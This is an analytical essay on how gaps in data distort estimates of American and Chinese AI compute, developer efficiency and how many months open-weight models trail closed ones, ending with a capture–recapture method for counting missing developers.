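A few secret clusters can matter more than many public ones. Suppose a country has nine clusters of 1,000 chips and one of 100,000. If the owner of the large cluster keeps it secret, a list can include 90% of the clusters but only 8% of the chips. More web searches would mostly find more small clusters whose owners are happy to publicise them.

Commercial secrecy probably lowers coverage of American compute the most, because American companies own the most computing hardware, while legal risk mainly lowers coverage of Chinese compute. The two errors partly cancel out in each country's share of the total, but there is no reason to expect them to do so exactly.

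### The American lead in compute

Figures based on ownership make the American lead look larger than figures based on use do. At the end of 2025, the five US hyperscalers owned about 14.2 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's figure for Chinese companies was about 1.16 million, which gives a ratio of 12 to one. Adding ChinaTalk's estimates for smuggled chips and smaller Chinese designers raises China's total to 1.8 million and lowers the ratio to eight to one.

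Chinese companies also rent about 1 million H100e abroad. If the hyperscalers own all of those chips, counting them for China instead gives the hyperscalers 13.2 million and China 2.8 million, a ratio of just under five to one. This comparison of national use is rough because the hyperscalers also rent to customers in other countries and other American companies own chips too. But the choice of what to include can more than halve the apparent lead.

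### Is the ranking safe?

Some researchers argue that errors in coverage are too small to change the order of countries. Pilz and colleagues considered their distribution "broadly representative" despite its gaps, and their data support ranking the United States first. The United States had five times China's recorded performance, so China could be ahead only if its coverage were less than a fifth of America's. Their check against outside totals put Chinese coverage at 10–20%, so American coverage would have to be above 50% for China to lead. But they found only 14–25% of Microsoft's chips, 5% of Google's H100s and few or none of Amazon's.

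The ownership estimates show a similarly wide gap between China and the hyperscalers. Even ChinaTalk's upper limit for China, 4.8 million H100 equivalents, is about a third of what the hyperscalers own.

Blablová and Rahman reached the same ranking using production and trade figures. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, and Nvidia legally delivered about 1 million GPUs to China. Blablová and Rahman thought smugglers had added tens of thousands more. CNAS's higher estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips that year wouldn't change their conclusion that China was not about to overtake the West. They also pointed to manufacturing problems that an undercount can't explain. Fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips reportedly worked, compared with 90% at TSMC.

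The argument is much weaker for smaller totals, since one undiscovered cluster could raise the European Union's recorded capacity by half. It is also weaker for individual developers such as Google DeepMind, whose share of Google's chips is largely guesswork.

Even when omissions leave the ranking unchanged, they can affect decisions that depend on the size of the gap. Releasing the 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong would increase China's compute by 52% on the ownership figure, but by only 21% on ChinaTalk's total. An official who used the ownership figure would think releasing them mattered more than twice as much.

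### Growth rates

When coverage changes over time, observed growth equals true growth multiplied by the ratio of new coverage to old. If a country's compute grows 2.5-fold a year for four years while coverage falls steadily from 20% to 10%, observed growth will be only 2.1-fold a year.

The starting point can matter even more for the most powerful machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7. The interval reflects the scatter among 57 known systems, so it doesn't account for systems the researchers never found. They found several machines from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, and couldn't tell whether they had missed similar ones in the following years.

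Summit, one of these earlier machines, was a US government supercomputer that was still the leader at the start of 2019. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, was just over 50 times as fast, so the leading speed grew only about 1.9-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system in June 2030 would be 100 times as fast as Colossus, but at 1.9-fold a year it would be only about 29 times as fast.

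The slower rate may not be the better forecast, because Summit mainly did scientific research. Company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year and public ones 1.9-fold. If the researchers missed large clusters from 2019 and 2020, true overall growth was slower than 2.5-fold a year, but if companies have become better at hiding their newest clusters, it was faster.

A change of method can also look like growth, which may have happened when Anthropic's estimated compute rose almost sixfold in 2025. Epoch AI has since reported that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The two growth rates would agree if Anthropic got about 40% more compute per dollar at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. That is plausible, but the change of method could explain some of the difference.

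### How efficient are Chinese developers?

One way to compare two developers' efficiency is to divide the compute one needed for a given result by the compute the other needed. If an American developer used 40 units and a Chinese developer is recorded as using 4, the Chinese developer looks ten times as efficient. If it actually used 8, it was only five times as efficient. Understating a developer's compute by any factor overstates its efficiency by the same factor.

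The American figure can also be wrong. If analysts understate both developers' compute by the same factor, the comparison is still correct. If they understate the Chinese figure by a factor of 3 and the American one by 1.5, they overstate the Chinese developer's relative efficiency by a factor of 2.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and a speculative 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for OpenAI's o1, a rival reasoning model. This tenfold difference is uncertain because the o1 figure rests on assumptions about which model OpenAI started from and how much training it added. Epoch AI's margin of error for "Speculative" records is a factor of 31. If that margin applies to the o1 figure, o1 could have used between a third of R1's compute and about 300 times as much.

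Differences in release dates also distort comparisons of compute and capability. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index after about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 with an estimated 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 11 times as much. But Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later, so some of its apparent efficiency comes from the extra time Moonshot had to learn from other developers' methods.

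The size of *k* depends on what the Chinese figure omits:

- Early experiments. If the final training run took a fifth of a programme's compute, as Cunningham suggested, comparing that run with a rival's whole programme overstates efficiency at least fivefold. DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training cost is the usual source of this mistake.
- Smuggled, rented and other uncounted chips. China's total is 2.4 times as high in ChinaTalk's estimate as in the ownership figures, so a national comparison based on ownership could overstate efficiency by 2.4.
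- Another developer's work. A company can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method often called distillation, without paying the full cost of developing the stronger model.

According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil much of DeepSeek-R1's ability into a smaller model, less than 0.03% of the number DeepSeek used to train V3. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, where R1 scored 97.3%, but only 62.1% on a harder science test, where R1 scored 71.5%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude's outputs in this way, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens.

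The company that makes the copy does save, but other developers couldn't repeat the savings without a stronger model to learn from. A forecast that attributes the savings to better engineering would overstate what the company could achieve if American developers cut off access to their models.

Epoch AI's essay examines whether developers with a tenth of their rivals' compute can make up the difference. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The essay argues that new algorithms probably don't favour the poorer developers, because testing ideas takes compute and richer companies can pay more for researchers. Copying published methods helps both sides. Distillation could make a developer several times as efficient, but probably not ten times.

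Hidden compute could account for some of the remaining gap. If a developer's true compute were 2.4 times its recorded amount, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about fourfold, which distillation might make up for. But the 2.4 multiple is a national figure and may not apply to any particular company. Chinese developers also haven't fully caught up, so there may be less of a gap to explain.

### How many months behind?

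Estimates of how far Chinese or open-weight models trail depend on which models testers include. Epoch AI found that the gap between American and Chinese models was similar to the gap between closed and open-weight models, because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights. It later measured the open-weight gap separately.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, compares their hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry also compares them in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a version of the ECI limited to cyber tests. Raschka (2026) gives the newest estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a general index designed to keep scores comparable over time.

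| Source | Comparison | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber only | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, cyber only | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
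| Raschka | Best open-weight model and closed models | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best US open-weight model and closed models | Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Much of the variation comes from the rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another. For the four-month figure, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of those samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have a higher central score, the lag rose to six months.

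A third estimate comes from the difference in scores, which averaged 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The same models can therefore be four, six or seven months behind, depending on the method.

Gaps between releases also add uncertainty to estimates of the lag. The commentator scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a lagging model rarely has the same score as an earlier leader, so analysts have to compare it with a slightly better or worse one. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. That was 256 days after GPT-5, which scored 150.0, but only 153 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Its lag is about eight months by the first comparison and five by the second. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to the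 Chinese and US models.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Measuring only on release days therefore gives a shorter lag than Epoch AI's method, which averages over every day.

AISI's results also depend on the type of test. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders.

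A lag in months is a weak guide to how far ahead the current leader is. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February on the short tasks. But in April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber when it was released, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

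### Comparing only released models

All of these estimates depend on public release dates. If American developers hold finished models back for longer than Chinese developers do, the measured lag is too short:

true lag = measured lag + American delay − Chinese delay

Suppose Anthropic had a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro 60 days before it released one, and Moonshot finished K3.1 Pro 14 days before publishing its weights. Moonshot would then have been 110 days behind Anthropic in developing such a model, rather than the 64 days between their releases.

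The American delay is probably longer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that some US developers were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese developers pressed ahead. But Chinese developers can hold models back too. In August, Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI listed in October as the top open-weight model for cyber. Because nobody outside the companies can reliably measure either delay, the size of the error is less certain than its direction.

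The choice of tests also tends to make the lag look shorter. Epoch AI found evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder to improve public scores. Relying on a single test can also be very misleading. For example, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, but the model was six to seven months behind on Barry's broader index.

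Other omissions can make the lag look longer. The data behind Epoch AI's four-month estimate have no ECI score for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026. If V4 Pro was better than Kimi K2.6, the true gap was smaller for the last five weeks of the period. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it didn't adjust its tests to get the best from them. A comparison of open-weight models leaves out closed Chinese models such as ByteDance's Doubao, so it could overstate how far behind China is.

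These errors probably don't cancel out. The evidence from 2026 supports a lag of roughly three to seven months for public models. The lag is probably longer if models that developers have built but not released are included.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

Two overlapping lists can help estimate how many developers are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations, and statistical offices use a version of it to check censuses.

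Suppose list A has 60 developers and list B has 50, with 40 on both. List A therefore includes 80% of the developers on list B. If it also includes 80% of all developers, the total is 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75. The general formula is:

estimated total = (names on A × names on B) ÷ names on both

The two lists have 70 different names between them, so the method implies that five developers are missing from both.

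This works only if being on one list doesn't make a developer more likely to be on the other. Famous developers usually break that assumption because they attract attention from researchers, journalists and regulators alike. The next table gives an example with the same list sizes and overlap.

| Developers | True number | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 40 | 40 | 36 | 36 |
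| Obscure | 70 | 20 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 110 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

The formula still gives 75 developers, with five missing from both lists, but there are really 110, with 40 missing from both. Famous developers make up 36 of the 40 names the lists share, so the large overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are.

Applying the formula separately to each group corrects the error. It gives 40 × 36 ÷ 36 = 40 famous developers and 20 × 14 ÷ 4 = 70 obscure ones. But the second estimate depends on only four shared names, and would be 93 with three or 56 with five. Researchers would also have to sort developers into groups without knowing how many they had missed.

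Shared sources, like fame, can make the estimate too low. Stanford's AI Index and Our World in Data both use Epoch AI's model database, so agreement between them doesn't measure how complete that database is. Mismatched names inflate the estimate. If researchers count xAI and SpaceXAI as different companies, and do the same with Zhipu and Z.ai, the overlap in the first example falls from 40 to 38 and the estimate rises from 75 to 79.

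The two lists must also be meant to cover the same population. New York's register and China's service filings would share few names because their rules select different companies, and the small overlap would inflate the formula's estimate of missing developers. The method also cannot detect a developer that has no chance of being on either list. Even a large defence ministry laboratory would have no effect on the overlap if it published no models and filed nothing with a regulator.
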